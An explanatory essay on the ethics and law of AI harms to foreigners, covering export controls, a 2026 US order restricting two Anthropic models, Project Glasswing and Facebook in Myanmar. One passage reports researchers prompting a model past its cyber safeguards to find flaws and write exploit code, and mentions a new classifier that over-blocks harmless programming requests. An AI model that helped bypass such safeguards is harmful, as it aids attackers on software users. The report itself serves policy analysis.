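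Now suppose a company releases a model that makes it easier for criminals to empty savings accounts in Kenya. This is much closer to doing harm, and on Pogge's principle the Kenyans' losses should count in full. The criminals commit the thefts, which reduces the company's share of the blame but does not remove it if the company could foresee the thefts and prevent many of them cheaply. Similarly, a shopkeeper who sells petrol to a man threatening to burn down a house shares the blame for the fire.

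Failing to test in a foreign language is the hardest of the three cases to classify. A government institute in London that never tests a model in Tigrinya has failed to help Tigrinya speakers. The developer's position is different because it released the model. If a hospital uses it to translate discharge notes and a mistranslation injures a patient, the developer has contributed to the injury, even though skipping the test was an omission, just as a driver who fails to brake contributes to a crash.

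Whether an act counts as harm depends on the baseline, the situation with which one compares the result. Goodin notices this problem in one of his own legal examples, where he cannot say whether a fair hearing for a foreigner is a benefit or the absence of an injury. In an invented AI case, 100 patients a year in one district die of an infection that doctors miss. A model introduced without any testing in the local language saves 25 of them, but its translation errors kill 15 others who would have lived. The resulting 90 deaths are 10 fewer than without the model, but 15 more than if testing had prevented the translation errors.

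The district has 10 fewer deaths than it would have had with no model, but 15 more than it would have had with a tested one. Whichever comparison one uses, 15 particular patients are dead who would be alive if the company had stayed away. The company can reasonably say that it helped the district, but it also harmed those patients.

Pogge's best-known argument has the same problem on a larger scale. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), he argued that rich countries harm the poor by upholding rules that let whoever holds power in a country sell its resources and borrow in its name. His critics ask what he is comparing those rules with, since poor countries might be even poorer without any world trade. Nagel lists some of the same rules but denies that economic ties alone create the duties of justice that citizens owe one another.

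A strict rule against harm could also encourage companies to block languages instead of testing them. A developer could avoid all mistakes in Tigrinya by blocking it, but this would leave its speakers without the tool. So even a weak duty to help still matters. Blocking a language is hard to defend when proper testing costs little compared with the good the model would do.

### Risk without consent or benefit

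People who use a chatbot have accepted its terms of service. This is weak consent, since few people read the terms, but users who dislike the risk can usually stop. Non-users haven't agreed to anything and often can't opt out, since, for example, no phone setting prevents a stranger from cloning their voice.

Benefiting from an activity can partly take the place of consenting to its risks. Drivers endanger one another without asking, and most people accept this because every driver gains from the roads. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that the law should treat such reciprocal risks differently from risks that run only one way. A pilot whose plane falls on a house has imposed a danger that the householder did not impose on him. Many foreigners who don't use AI are in the householder's position. A domestic non-user may get some return through taxes and public services, and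 has a vote.

A foreigner who never uses the model can also gain from it. Researchers might use it to find a malaria drug that later saves her child, for example. An assessor who relies on that benefit should show that it is likely to reach her, and even then the company has accepted the risk on her behalf. Her government can sometimes make that choice for her, as when a health ministry approves a medical model, but its approval counts for much less if the risk falls on a minority that the government persecutes.

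Requiring actual consent from everyone would give each of eight billion people a veto, so nobody could release anything. It makes more sense to treat missing consent and missing benefit as reasons to limit risk more strictly and to spend more on reducing it.

### Adding up losses or comparing people one by one

Even people who count everyone equally disagree about how to combine their interests. Aggregate approaches, such as utilitarianism and cost-benefit analysis, add up all the gains and losses. Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), rules out an action if someone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. It compares individuals' complaints one at a time, so many small benefits cannot simply outweigh one person's death.

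Suppose two releases each give ten million users a benefit worth $50 per person and cause ten expected deaths among foreign non-users. The first exposes one million people to a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. The second exposes ten million people to a 1-in-1,000,000 risk. At $13 million per death, wherever it occurs, each release has $500 million in benefits and $130 million in losses.

Contractualists disagree about when to assess the complaints. On the *ex ante* version, each person complains about the risk before anyone knows who will die. At the same rate, a 1-in-100,000 risk is worth $130 and a 1-in-1,000,000 risk $13. On the *ex post* version, the complaint comes from the people who die.

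| Approach | One million people at 1 in 100,000 | Ten million people at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up | Acceptable: $500 million exceeds $130 million | Acceptable: $500 million exceeds $130 million |
| *Ex ante* complaints | Unacceptable: $130 exceeds $50 | Acceptable: $13 is less than $50 |
| *Ex post* complaints | Unacceptable: a death outweighs $50 | Unacceptable: a death outweighs $50 |

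All three approaches have problems. Adding up benefits and harms can let users' small conveniences outweigh strangers' deaths. Under the *ex ante* version, a company can weaken each person's complaint by spreading the risk of the same number of deaths over more people, which is easy with AI systems that have a global reach. The *ex post* version, applied this simply, would ban road building and air travel. Scanlon avoided that result by asking whether people had taken reasonable precautions, since a life in which nobody could take any risk would also be a heavy burden. For an AI company, this shifts attention from the size of the benefits to the burden of adding one more safeguard.

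Nagel's account of rights fits better with the contractualist side. He writes that rights guarantee each person a protected status rather than a net benefit for everyone together. But numbers clearly matter when the complaints are equally serious, as in a choice between a safeguard that would prevent ten deaths and one that would prevent a million. Scanlon allowed numbers to break such ties, and any plausible policy on AI catastrophes has to do at least that.

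People's sympathies complicate these arguments. The Uehiro Centre's *Fellow-Citizens, Foreigners, and Statistical Lives* recalls how the deaths of four trapped Welsh miners dominated the British news, and suggests that most of us care much more about compatriots than foreigners and about identifiable people than "statistical lives". At the time of a release, foreign non-users are usually statistical lives too, so reviewers who rely on their sympathies will probably notice them last.

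### A say for everyone affected

Some people would object to the release even if the company had weighed every interest correctly, because no one had asked them. The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Following it would address the complaint about domination that Douglas et al. raised, and it applies to a Kenyan non-user as much as to a Californian one.

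The main difficulty with the all-affected principle is that nobody can tell who is affected until they know what the options are. A company's decision about whether to release a model in Swahili affects people the model might mislead and people who would go without it. If a Hausa version is also an option, the decision affects tens of millions more. Someone has to choose the options before anyone knows who should vote, and that choice also affects people. Goodin worked through this problem in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) and concluded that the principle points towards giving nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything.

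Equal votes would also be strange when the stakes are so unequal. Ten million users who would each gain a little could outvote the few thousand people who might die. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that power should be in proportion to each person's stake, but whoever measures the stakes would then have much of the power.

A narrower principle would give a say only to people whom a decision legally binds. This is easier to apply and close to Nagel's view, but it excludes most foreign non-users, because an American release decision does not legally bind them. It would be more practical to keep the broad principle but give people something less than a vote. Before a release, a company could consult the groups it identifies as likely victims in its own risk assessment and publish its reply to their objections. The company would still choose whom to consult,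 but outsiders could at least point out whom it had missed.

### Whether a company may be partial

A company that sells a model worldwide cannot easily justify partiality to compatriots on the same grounds as a government. Its customers share a product, but few of them feel any will to live together. Nagel's argument does not apply because the company does not rule Americans in their own name. Like a government, it acts as an agent, but for its shareholders, who may live anywhere. On Goodin's theory, its special responsibility would most naturally cover the people its product can hurt, because the company is best placed to prevent the harm.

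Companies have their own reasons to favour some people. A paying customer can expect technical support that a stranger cannot, because the company promised it. A company must also obey the law of its home country, and it may reasonably agree to help defend that country. But these reasons cover only particular services and legal duties, and none entitles a company to treat a non-user's death in Lagos as less serious than one in San Francisco.

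Some leading developers have also promised more than ordinary companies do. OpenAI's 2018 charter says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and Anthropic has committed to judging costs and benefits for the world at large. Both operate through Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The statute does not limit those people to Americans, though only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty.

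A mission to benefit humanity rules out open favouritism, but it concerns a total, and a company can raise the total while leaving some people worse off. If a model brings large gains to a billion users and ruins ten thousand non-users, its developer could sincerely say it had fulfilled its mission. A company that took contractualism seriously would also have to explain what it could have done for the ten thousand and what that would have required.

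A developer may argue that putting its own country first is the best way to serve everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an argument of this kind in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposing that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI and then share the benefits more widely. Singer's test allows such reasoning, because under it partiality is justified by its results for everyone. But this defence depends on the benefits being shared, and the people waiting for them would not decide when the sharing begins.

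## Export controls and decisions about who gets access

The US Commerce Department helps decide whether people abroad can buy American AI chips or use American models. It does this through export controls, which require government permission to send goods, software or knowledge to foreign places or people. Most AI export controls aim to protect the country that imposes them, usually from a rival's army or intelligence service, but a few aim to protect foreigners, often from their own governments.

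### How an export control works

An American exporter first checks whether the item is on the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list of controlled items, where the most powerful AI chips have their own entry. The exporter then checks the destination, the end user (whoever will finally have the item) and what that user will do with it. A chip that needs no licence for a buyer in Canada may need one for a buyer in Malaysia, and officials would almost certainly refuse a licence for North Korea.

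Officials review licence applications under a published policy. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve. Under "case-by-case review", they judge each sale on its facts. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company at once, without public notice. Officials can take all these steps without estimating how a refusal would harm people in the destination country.

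An export can also happen inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. If a laboratory in Boston gives controlled designs to a Kenyan engineer, it has legally exported them to Kenya.

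Under American export law, a "foreign person" is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. A Kenyan studying in Boston on a student visa is therefore foreign under export law, although the cost-benefit guidance in Circular A-4 counts her as domestic.

### Chips and country tiers

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) justified the rule on the grounds that rivals could use powerful AI for cyberattacks and for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance, and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". The surveillance reason concerns harm to foreigners,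 since a rival government mostly watches its own people.

The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could buy practically none. Most other countries faced a cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over about three years, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. The top tier included no African or Latin American countries and only 10 of the EU's 27 members. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

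The AI Diffusion Rule's country tiers reflected alliances and the chance that chips would end up in China, not how badly a country needed computing power. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* says the rule was also designed partly to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, which is an economic aim as much as a safety one.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS called the rule bureaucratic and bad for American innovation. According to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, BIS also said the rule hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The interests of people in those countries thus affected the decision through the harm to US diplomatic relations.

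The United States has controlled chip exports to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly. In January 2026, BIS moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters must certify that the United States has enough of the product to avoid delaying American orders, and that production for China will not take factory capacity from chips for American users (Federal Register, 2026). They must also certify that total shipments of a given chip to China and Macau will not exceed half the number American customers have received.

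These conditions protect American customers from delays caused by factories making chips for China, but they do not protect a Brazilian hospital whose order is delayed for the same reason. They also do not mention surveillance, although officials could still consider it in a case-by-case review.

The most recent rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide computing power equivalent to more than roughly 760 H200 chips to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

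The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there. Buyers headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exclusion, so an American company's data centre in Malaysia may get its chips without a licence while a Malaysian university has to apply for one. Diversion may well be a problem in these countries, but the requirement also burdens universities that have no part in smuggling.

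At the same time, BIS formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule, including its entry for model weights. As of the end of 2026, American export law has detailed rules for AI chips but no standing entry for the models that run on them.

### The order to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

For eighteen days in June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, and they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, especially in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending software.

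On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. Effective immediately, the company had to apply for a licence before sending either model to any destination worldwide or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the requirement as the first export control to target specific AI models.

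The order restricted access by location and by nationality, so it applied to an American in Nairobi, a Kenyan in Boston, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, which limited the damage.

The dispute began with a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the rival accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow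 and revealed only minor flaws that were already known.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from China.

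Lutnick first eased the controls two weeks after the order, in a letter of 26 June quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed under control. Only American organisations regained Mythos 5 at this stage, so a German engineer at an approved American company could use the model before a hospital in Germany could.

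The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, a small inconvenience for users everywhere. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 among its other American and international partners.

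### Whose security the order protected

Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use Anthropic's models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. An administration official told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened America's national security systems, perhaps within weeks.

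The lockdown also gave people abroad some protection. Russian hackers with access to the models might attack Ukrainian power stations before American ones, and nobody could use the models for that while they were off. But according to the official, the lockdown would end when American systems were ready. A power company in Ghana with the same weaknesses might need another year, and its readiness was not a condition for turning the models back on.

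The order was also much broader than its stated target. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet restricted every foreigner in the world. A spy can open an account in Germany as easily as in China, and an official could defend the order's breadth on that ground. But a spy can also borrow an American's account, and the order did not bar Americans.

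It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user receives answers but not the weights, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy many of a model's abilities by training on its answers, a method called distillation. Rozenshtein considers the government's legal framework plausible on its face, but points out that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members doubted existing law went that far.

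If remote access counts as an export, the Commerce Department can cut a foreign hospital off from an American model by writing to the developer. The hospital would get no hearing and might never learn the reason. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, it objected that the directive had not gone through a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts.

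Most of the recorded opposition was American. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. The questions covered his legal authority, his evidence and his criteria for restoring access, but none concerned the effect on people abroad.

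Axios reported that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies, which it did not name. CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between the United States and Europe, wrote that the order had hurt people who defend computer systems, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that the cutoff had not improved safety. That claim is too strong, since officials could not know in the first few days how serious the technique was. A short pause was much easier to justify than restoring access by nationality.

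### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had already been deciding which organisations abroad could use its strongest cyber model. In early April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version, to roughly 50 organisations under Project Glasswing. The partners used it to find more than 10,000 serious or critical flaws in their own software.

On 2 June, ten days before the government's order, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and many maintained software that other organisations depend on. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access.

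Anthropic limited access mainly because a tool for finding flaws also helps attackers. It wrote that it did not have safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of those abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and wanted defenders to use the time to prepare. The 200 partners were a very small share of the hundreds of thousands of organisations that it estimated would eventually need such tools.

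The choice of partners favoured software with a very large reach. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible when places are limited. But Rwanda has about 14 million people, so even an attack on its national power company that blacked out the entire country would fall far short of that number. Although Anthropic did not make the 100 million a formal requirement, the effect resembles that of a fixed damage threshold, which small countries can rarely reach.

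### Misuse and undefended systems

An example with invented numbers shows how the decision can depend on whose losses count. Suppose Anthropic is considering 1,000 hospitals outside the United States. Without the model, each has a 4% chance of a crippling cyberattack in the coming year. With it, the chance is 3%, so access prevents 10 attacks:

1,000 × (4% − 3%) = 10

Each new partner also adds a 1-in-10,000 chance that someone steals or abuses its access, or 0.1 expected cases of misuse across all the hospitals. If each case leads to 50 successful attacks, 20 of them in the United States, wider access causes 5 attacks on average, 2 of them on Americans.

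| Whose attacks count | Attacks prevented | Attacks caused | Result of wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 10 | 5 | 5 fewer attacks |
| Americans' only | 0 | 2 | 2 more attacks |

An American official who counted only attacks at home would refuse wider access, while one who counted attacks everywhere would agree to it. But the result also depends heavily on how much harm misuse would do. If each case of misuse led to 200 attacks, wider access would cause 20 attacks and prevent 10, and even an official who gave foreigners full weight should refuse. Nobody has good evidence for these numbers, so people who care equally about everyone could reasonably disagree about how far to expand Glasswing.

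Fixes to shared software also protect hospitals that have no access to the model, which strengthens the case for a small programme. If those fixes alone cut each hospital's risk from 4% to 3.3%, direct access would prevent only 3 more attacks while still causing 5. The hospitals' patients would then be better off if access stayed with the shared software's maintainers.

That argument does not apply to software that only one country uses. A partner in California has no reason to scan the Kenyan tax authority's website or the code behind a local mobile-money service, and it may have no legal right to do so. Either the operators of these systems need access themselves, or someone with access needs to work on the systems for them. Anthropic could arrange the latter without giving out more accounts, for example by having an existing partner scan a foreign government's code when that government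 asks.

Access also achieves little without people who can act on the results. Anthropic found that the bottleneck had moved from discovering flaws to checking, disclosing and repairing them. A water company with one overworked technician might get a list of 300 flaws and be no safer a month later. Money for two more technicians could help it more than access to the model.

### Controls meant to protect foreigners

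Some export controls exist because of what a buyer might do to people in another country. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most of the rules above, lists protecting human rights among the purposes of American controls. In October 2019, the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations, including the camera maker Hikvision and the face-recognition company SenseTime, to its Entity List, citing the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Organisations on the list need a special licence to receive American goods.

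In November 2021, the US Commerce Department added to its Entity List NSO Group, an Israeli company whose spyware foreign governments had used against journalists and activists. The people whose phones these governments secretly infected were clearly not users of the spyware, and the harm to them was a reason for the restriction.

These listings depend on somebody finding evidence of the abuse and persuading American officials to act, which is easier when the buyer is from a rival state than from an ally. The Entity List still affects AI chips. Under the January 2026 rule, the exporter of an H200 must certify that existing restrictions on users don't prohibit the sale, so a listed surveillance company remains blocked.

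The EU's dual-use regulation, rewritten in 2021, covers goods and software with both civilian and military uses and has special rules for cyber-surveillance tools. Even if a tool is not on the EU's control list, the exporter needs a licence once the authorities have told it that the tool may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that discovers such an intention through its own checks must notify the authorities, which then decide whether to require a licence.

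The weakness is the definition of a cyber-surveillance item, which covers only items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. Spyware clearly fits. Software that recognises faces through cameras in plain view is harder to place, because people can see the cameras but may not know that software is identifying them. Credit scoring and automated welfare decisions generally fall outside the definition, however much harm they do.

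### What the EU bans at home and lets companies export

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring and emotion recognition in schools and workplaces. European companies may still be able to export the banned systems, unless the EU's dual-use regulation or sanctions prohibit it.

The European Parliament tried to close this gap. In June 2023 it adopted a text that covered European providers selling prohibited systems outside the Union, reasoning that practices that violate fundamental rights in Europe are just as unacceptable elsewhere. The provision was dropped in negotiations with the member states. Amnesty International criticised the result as a double standard that let companies profit from technology the EU considers too harmful for its own residents. In 2020, Amnesty had reported that French, Swedish and Dutch companies had sold surveillance technology,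 including face and emotion recognition, to Chinese buyers.

A legal explanation for leaving exports out is that the AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise its internal market, whereas exports belong to trade policy. But legislators could have passed a separate rule on exports, as they did for instruments of torture and execution such as gallows and electric chairs, which European companies have been barred from exporting since 2006.

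A better argument for the exemption is that other countries should decide for themselves which systems they allow. This is persuasive when people disagree about an acceptable level of risk, as they might over a medical model. It is much weaker for social scoring, where the buyer is often the government that will do the scoring. A European company can learn very little from that government's consent about whether the people being scored would agree.

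Some defenders of exports also argue that another country would sell the system anyway. That may be true of ordinary face recognition, which many companies make, and a ban would then do less good. But it is a poor reason for the EU to allow the sale, because the same argument would justify selling gallows.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights decides on access for every country at once. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once the weights are public, so export controls have to work at other points in the chain. American rules generally exempt published software and technology, and the diffusion rule's control on weights also excluded open models. A company might therefore need a licence to let one Kenyan engineer work with its secret weights, but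 not to publish them worldwide.

Controls on digital goods have a poor record, and *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) observes that they have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods. Anyone with the file can copy a published model in an afternoon, and customs officers can't stop that the way they can stop a crate of chips.

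Open release has advantages for people abroad. A hospital in Nairobi can run a downloaded model on its own computers, adapt it to Swahili and keep patients' records in the building. Officials in Washington cannot switch the model off, and after June 2026 that is a good reason for a foreign hospital to prefer an open Chinese model to a better American one.

Releasing a model's weights publicly is permanent, which makes mistakes hard to correct. When Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could withdraw the model, train a new classifier and bring it back. If the weights had been public, copies of the old version would have stayed in use, and attackers could have removed its safeguards through further training. Victims in any country would have had no company to ask for a fix.

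Developers of open models have begun to plan for when to withhold them. DeepSeek, the Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights, set conditions for doing so in December 2026. Developers have to apply such conditions before they publish a model's weights, and the conditions will protect people abroad only if the developer tests for harm to them.

Staged release is a compromise between publishing a model's weights immediately and never publishing them. The developer first gives defenders access to the model on its own servers, allows them a few months to fix the vulnerabilities they find, and then publishes the weights. This would help most with shared software. For local systems, the benefit would depend on who was invited to the first stage. A country with no invited organisation would get the model on the same day as the people planning to attack its systems.

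## What happened when a platform was not watched abroad: Myanmar and after

A company can offer its product in a country without monitoring how people use it there. Facebook, whose parent company was renamed Meta in 2021, reached Myanmar in 2011. Years later, it still had only one or two people who could read the Burmese posts that users reported. In 2017, after a long campaign of hatred on the platform, Myanmar's security forces killed thousands of Rohingya, a largely Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. What people read on Facebook could harm others who did not use it.

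### Early warnings and few reviewers

Around 2010, about 1% of people in Myanmar had phones, according to GZERO Media's *Digital Incitement*. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018) noted that by 2018, roughly 20 million of the country's 50 million people used Facebook. The other 30 million did not use it, but their neighbours, local officials and soldiers might read about them there every day.

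Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) documents activists' repeated warnings to Facebook between 2012 and 2017, including several trips to its headquarters in California. In May 2015, according to a 2018 Reuters investigation, the entrepreneur David Madden told staff there that Facebook could play the part in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Deadly riots had already followed a false Facebook post in July 2014 that accused two Muslim men of raping a Buddhist girl in Mandalay, and the authorities had temporarily blocked the site.

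The company hired very few people in response until 2018.

| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2014 | 1 | Facebook staff, cited by Amnesty International |
| Early 2015 | 2 | Reuters investigation |
| 2017 | Not disclosed | – |
| August 2018 | More than 60 | Facebook |
| November 2018 | 99 | Facebook |

Even with 99 reviewers, Facebook had only one for every 200,000 users, and most of the reviewers started after the violence. Its software did not make up for the shortage. Reuters found that Facebook's automatic translation had turned a Burmese call to kill Muslims into a remark about rainbows. Rohingya refugees who later sued the company in the United States allege that the menu for reporting a post was only in English.

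### How ranking can spread a hateful post

Facebook's ranking system determines which posts each user sees first, and it favours posts that get many reactions, comments and shares. The refugees argue that this rewarded hatred. The American appeals court that heard their case illustrated the argument with two posts by the same user, a recipe for fish curry and a claim about an invented Rohingya plot against Buddhists. In this example, the claim attracts angry comments, so the system shows it to more people, who add more comments. The user learns to post more claims like it and fewer recipes.

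A simple model with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the system shows a post to 20 more people for every reaction. If e is the share of viewers who react, each round of viewers is r times as large as the one before:

r = 20 × e

If 2% of viewers react to the recipe, r is 0.4. The first 1,000 viewers lead to 400 more, then 160, and the total levels off at about 1,700. If 10% react to the plot, r is 2 and every round is twice as large as the last. After five more rounds, 63,000 people have seen it.

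Protesting against hateful posts could help them spread. Facebook supported a local peace campaign by releasing "flower speech" stickers, which people could add to hateful posts as a protest. One activist told Amnesty International that the system treated the stickers as a sign that people were enjoying the post. In the model, a post that 4% of viewers react to has an r of 0.8 and dies out. If another 2% of viewers add a peace sticker, r rises to 1.2 and the post keeps spreading.

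Changing the ranking can protect people whose language no reviewer reads. If Facebook showed a post to 8 more people per reaction instead of 20, r for the invented plot would fall from 2 to 0.8. Facebook could make that change without any Burmese speakers, but the change would also slow the spread of popular harmless posts and probably reduce advertising revenue somewhat.

The main evidence about Facebook's real system comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. In a document from August 2019, an employee wrote that virality, recommendations and the pursuit of engagement were "a significant part" of why hate speech flourished on the platform. Amnesty International concludes that Facebook's algorithms actively amplified incitement against the Rohingya and that Meta substantially contributed to the harm.

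The documents are better evidence about Facebook in general than about Myanmar in 2017, partly because several date from 2019. Amnesty also cites internal research from 2016, which found that recommendations "grow the problem" of extremism, but the Wall Street Journal reported that this research was on political groups in Germany. It seems very likely that ranking spread hatred in Myanmar too, but how many more people saw it as a result is unknown. Meta is best placed to find out.

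### What investigators found and what Facebook conceded

The United Nations set up a fact-finding mission on Myanmar in 2017. In March 2018 its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission was more careful in its written report that year. It called the role of social media "significant" and Facebook a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate, as Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) recounts.

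One Facebook post called a human rights defender a traitor for supposedly cooperating with the investigators, and commenters urged people to kill him. The investigators reported the post to Facebook several times and described the company's response as "slow and ineffective".

The mission did not estimate how much of the violence Facebook caused, and it asked for an independent and thorough examination of that question. The army had driven out hundreds of thousands of Rohingya in 1978 and again in the early 1990s, before Facebook existed, and it might have attacked in 2017 without Facebook. But a company can contribute to an atrocity that would have happened anyway, for example by making it easier to organise or more popular.

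Facebook commissioned and paid for its own assessment from BSR, a non-profit consultancy that kept editorial control. BSR worked on the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) from May to September of that year. By the time it appeared, Facebook had operated in Myanmar for seven years and most of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine State had fled.

In the company's response, *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) wrote that the assessment found Facebook had not been "doing enough" before 2018 to stop people using it to incite violence, and he agreed that it could and should do more. Many news outlets reported this as an admission of guilt. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) objected that the assessment itself, which it called "anodyne", gave a different picture.

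Facebook admitted only that it had moderated too little. That is compatible with its account of itself, as reported in PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022), as a neutral platform that malicious people misused. Facebook did not accept that its own ranking system had promoted the hatred. When Amnesty International asked Meta what it had done before 2017 to prevent such amplification, the company said it had invested significantly in Myanmar since then but could not discuss the earlier period because of lawsuits.

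In August 2018, Facebook banned the commander of Myanmar's army, Min Aung Hlaing, who had used his page to deny that a Rohingya race existed in the country. In 2019, it began showing posts from repeat offenders in Myanmar to fewer people, which changed ranking rather than moderation. It also kept data from 2018 and later began giving it to UN investigators collecting evidence of international crimes, according to an update to Facebook (2018).

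The refugees have received nothing from the company. Some of them asked it to pay for a $1 million education project in the Bangladeshi camps as a remedy for harm, and it refused, saying it did not directly engage in philanthropy.

### Where the money and attention went

Haugen's documents also showed how Facebook divided its efforts among countries. At the end of 2019, according to The Verge, staff planning for elections put Brazil, India and the United States in "tier zero", which got war rooms and continuous monitoring. Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel and Italy were in tier one, and 22 other countries were in tier two. For the rest of the world, staff would generally review election material only if a moderator escalated it.

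Advertising revenue alone can't explain this list, because Iran blocks Facebook and each Indian user brings in little money. The tiers concerned elections, so a country with none coming up might reasonably rank low, but it could still be close to mass violence.

The figures on misinformation were more lopsided. The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook's employees and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding and dealing with false or misleading posts, and only 13% of those hours went to content from outside the United States. North Americans made up about 10% of daily users, according to the New York Times. If all of them are counted as Americans, the effort per user in the United States was about 60 times the effort per user elsewhere:

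(87% ÷ 10%) ÷ (13% ÷ 90%) ≈ 60

Meta replied that the figures left out its outside fact-checking partners, most of whom worked in other countries. That is a fair objection to the exact ratio, and 2020 was also an American presidential election year. But the company could evidently find staff for foreign content when advertisers were at risk. The Journal found that, outside the United States, Facebook spent almost three times as many hours on "brand safety", which includes keeping advertisements away from offensive posts, as on misinformation.

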